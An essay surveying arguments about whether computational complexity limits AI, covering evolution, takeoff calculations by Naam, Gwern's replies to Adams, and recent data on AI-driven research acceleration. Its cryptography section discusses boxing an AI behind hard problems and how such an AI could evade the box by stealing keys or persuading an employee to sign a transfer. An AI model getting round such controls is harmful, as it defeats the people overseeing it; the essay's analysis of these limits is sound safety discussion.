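Guerzhoy starts from the fact that evolution produced brains that can think and talk. If minds are physical, P ≠ NP, and producing creatures with human-level language is computationally intractable, he argues, then an exponentially unlikely event must have happened on Earth. That isn't impossible, because anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it happened. But Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. He concludes that people who combine a physical view of the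 mind with claims of intractability may be begging the question when they assume P ≠ NP.

A simpler explanation is that producing such creatures was tractable. Even if designing minds is NP-hard in general, evolution didn't have to solve every instance. It produced one species with human language, and that may have been an easy case. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt P ≠ NP, but good reason to think that a physical process with limited resources can produce a human-level mind.

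*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard it is to discover algorithms for general reasoning. One commenter objects that evolution had an "unimaginably vast" amount of physical computation available.

A rough calculation supports both. If 10³⁰ microbes are alive at any time and each divides once a week, 3.5 billion years allow about 2 × 10⁴¹ divisions. Blind search with that many trials could settle only about 137 yes-or-no choices, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Evolution must therefore have built on partial successes, so a path of small improvements existed. But 10⁴¹ trials is far more than engineers could run. At a billion trials a second, a computer would complete about 4 × 10²⁶ in the age of the universe. The post replies that most of the progress that mattered came in the last few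 million years, and speculates that planet-sized or larger computers might reproduce it in a few years. Evolution therefore sets an upper limit, but it may be too high to be very useful in practice.

We also can't easily rule out that intelligence evolved by luck. In an online discussion of AI and complexity, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who claims to study complexity theory, pointed out that we would not be discussing intelligence if it had not evolved. Another commenter replied that octopuses, dolphins and crows are clever too, and that we could be here to ask the question even if they were not. This makes it less likely that intelligence in general evolved by luck, but none of these animals has human language, so the step to human intelligence could still have been lucky.

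Cognitive scientists also appeal to evolution to explain how thinking can be tractable, for example by proposing that it gave us a well-chosen set of simple rules or many specialised mental modules. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that such proposals only move the difficulty to evolution, which then has to find the right rules or modules. Guerzhoy's argument partly answers this, since evolution evidently found something that works. It doesn't follow that evolution found the best possible set of rules, and finding that set could well be intractable.

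The argument from evolution also does not refute the Ingenia Theorem's claim about learning. Human minds evolved through selection among whole animals, not through imitation of recorded human behaviour. Producing a system can be much easier than reconstructing it from its behaviour, as with an encryption program whose key is secret. So evolution may show that human-level minds can be built without showing that imitation is a good way to build them.

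### What a million times more computing buys

A different claim is that computational complexity limits every intelligence. Such a limit applies to people too, so it could only restrict how far machines surpass human intelligence, not prevent them from reaching it.

Tasks that take exponential time provide the best evidence for a cap on intelligence. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

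Other running times give very different results:

| Steps the task takes | Largest n before | Largest n with a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2^(n/10) | 50 | about 250 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 70 |

A better algorithm can achieve more than better hardware. With a budget of 2⁵⁰ steps, reducing the steps required from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2) would raise the largest solvable n from 50 to 100. A very capable system might be good at finding such algorithms.

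### Naam's calculation

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, uses this kind of reasoning against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs in less and less time. He points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still can't solve the exact equations for molecules with more than a few electrons. Even their fastest approximations take a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the molecule's size.

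Suppose that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it would design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because √2 is about 1.41. The next AI would be only 19% more intelligent than that one, and the gains would keep shrinking. All the gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

The calculation counts only each new AI's improvement over the one before. An earlier version of the essay used the same √2 and concluded that the successor would be only 70% as intelligent as its designer. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern quotes that version and objects that an AI could avoid this loss simply by copying itself.

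A more natural model keeps the N² assumption but has no ceiling. Suppose that reaching intelligence level I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI at level I does I units a year. Going from level 1 to 2 takes 3 units of work and going from 10 to 11 takes 21, but the AI works faster as it becomes more intelligent, so each step takes two years. Intelligence rises steadily for as long as the process continues. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so there is no takeoff, but the AI still ends up far ahead of people.

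Naam says he fully believes that engineers can build digital minds with human-level reasoning, so his argument is only about what happens afterwards. *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) replied that the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely, as do estimates of the number of alien civilisations.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, makes a more general case in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that people who fear superintelligence rely on a word with no technical definition and assume from the start that the machine has an almost unlimited ability to calculate. Complexity theory classifies problems instead of solvers, so its limits apply however clever the solver is. Adams expects an AI to face many intractable problems, just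 as we do.

Gwern sets out the steps that such an argument needs:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger sizes than the others.
4. Handling slightly larger sizes brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

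Gwern considers every one of them questionable or false. Real tasks rarely require the exact answer on the worst instance. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The remaining gap is also a different kind of limit, because no future intelligence could shorten the trip by more than that. A machine has much more room to do better where people are still far from the best solution.

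Small advantages can also bring large rewards in a competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of a leading program from 2016, and by those ratings the program would score about 94% against him. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes may gain a lot if its profit margin is only a few per cent. AI systems also have advantages that don't depend on solving larger instances, such as being able to run as many copies of themselves as the hardware allows.

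These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show that every task's difficulty can be avoided. Lazygraduatestudent accepts that an AI could dominate people at hard tasks without solving them perfectly, and objects mainly to treating such an AI as all-powerful. Working out who would win from a random position in Go might be beyond a computer the size of a galaxy, even though programs easily beat the best human players. Airline schedules and predictions of chaotic systems may also stay far from perfect.

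In a simple chaotic system whose errors double every day, measurements a million times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. That small advantage could be decisive for someone who needs to know next week's conditions before a rival does, but useless to someone who needs to know next year's. Gwern replies that people and machines can sometimes control what they can't predict. For example, a warehouse owner who paints lines on the floor for robots to follow doesn't need a robot that can find its way anywhere. This works only if the agent has the power to change its surroundings.

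### Cryptography against a very capable system

Cryptography is the best example of a limit that holds, because the designer of a cipher chooses the problem size, n. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If attackers became a million times faster, the designer could offset this by adding about 20 bits, which would require little extra computation from the cipher's users.

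NP-hardness alone doesn't give this protection. Adams's list of NP-complete problems includes packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on a version of this problem, and Adi Shamir broke it a few years later because the scheme's keys produced easy instances. Nobody has proved that today's public-key schemes are secure, so a very capable system might find an attack that people have missed. Still, the best ciphers have survived decades of expert attack, so it is reasonable to expect some to hold.

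Gwern agrees that an AI could not guess the key of a standard modern cipher, but thinks it would not need to. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by stealing keys, breaking into computers and tapping cables between data centres. Lazygraduatestudent answers that two people could use simple devices that run only a text editor and an encryption program. An attacker would then have to break the encryption or get hold of a device.

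Both points seem right, and together they limit Adams's suggestion that we build "boxes" for AI out of hard problems. If a bank requires a digital signature for every transfer, an AI without the key could not forge one, but it might still persuade an employee to sign. Such a box works only if every route to the harmful action requires solving the hard problem, and Adams admits he has no general method for turning cryptography into AI safety.

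### From theorems to measurements

Naam's more recent case against a takeoff, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), relies on data. He estimates that the process by which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He notes that on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He expects superhuman performance in areas where computers can check the answers, including formal mathematics, where many problems are intractable in general. He warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

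There is evidence on the other side. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion quotes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the faster progress at the AI company Anthropic since late 2025. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. But the report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it. Noahpinion says the disagreement depends on whether AI's ability to find new ideas improves faster than those ideas become harder to find.
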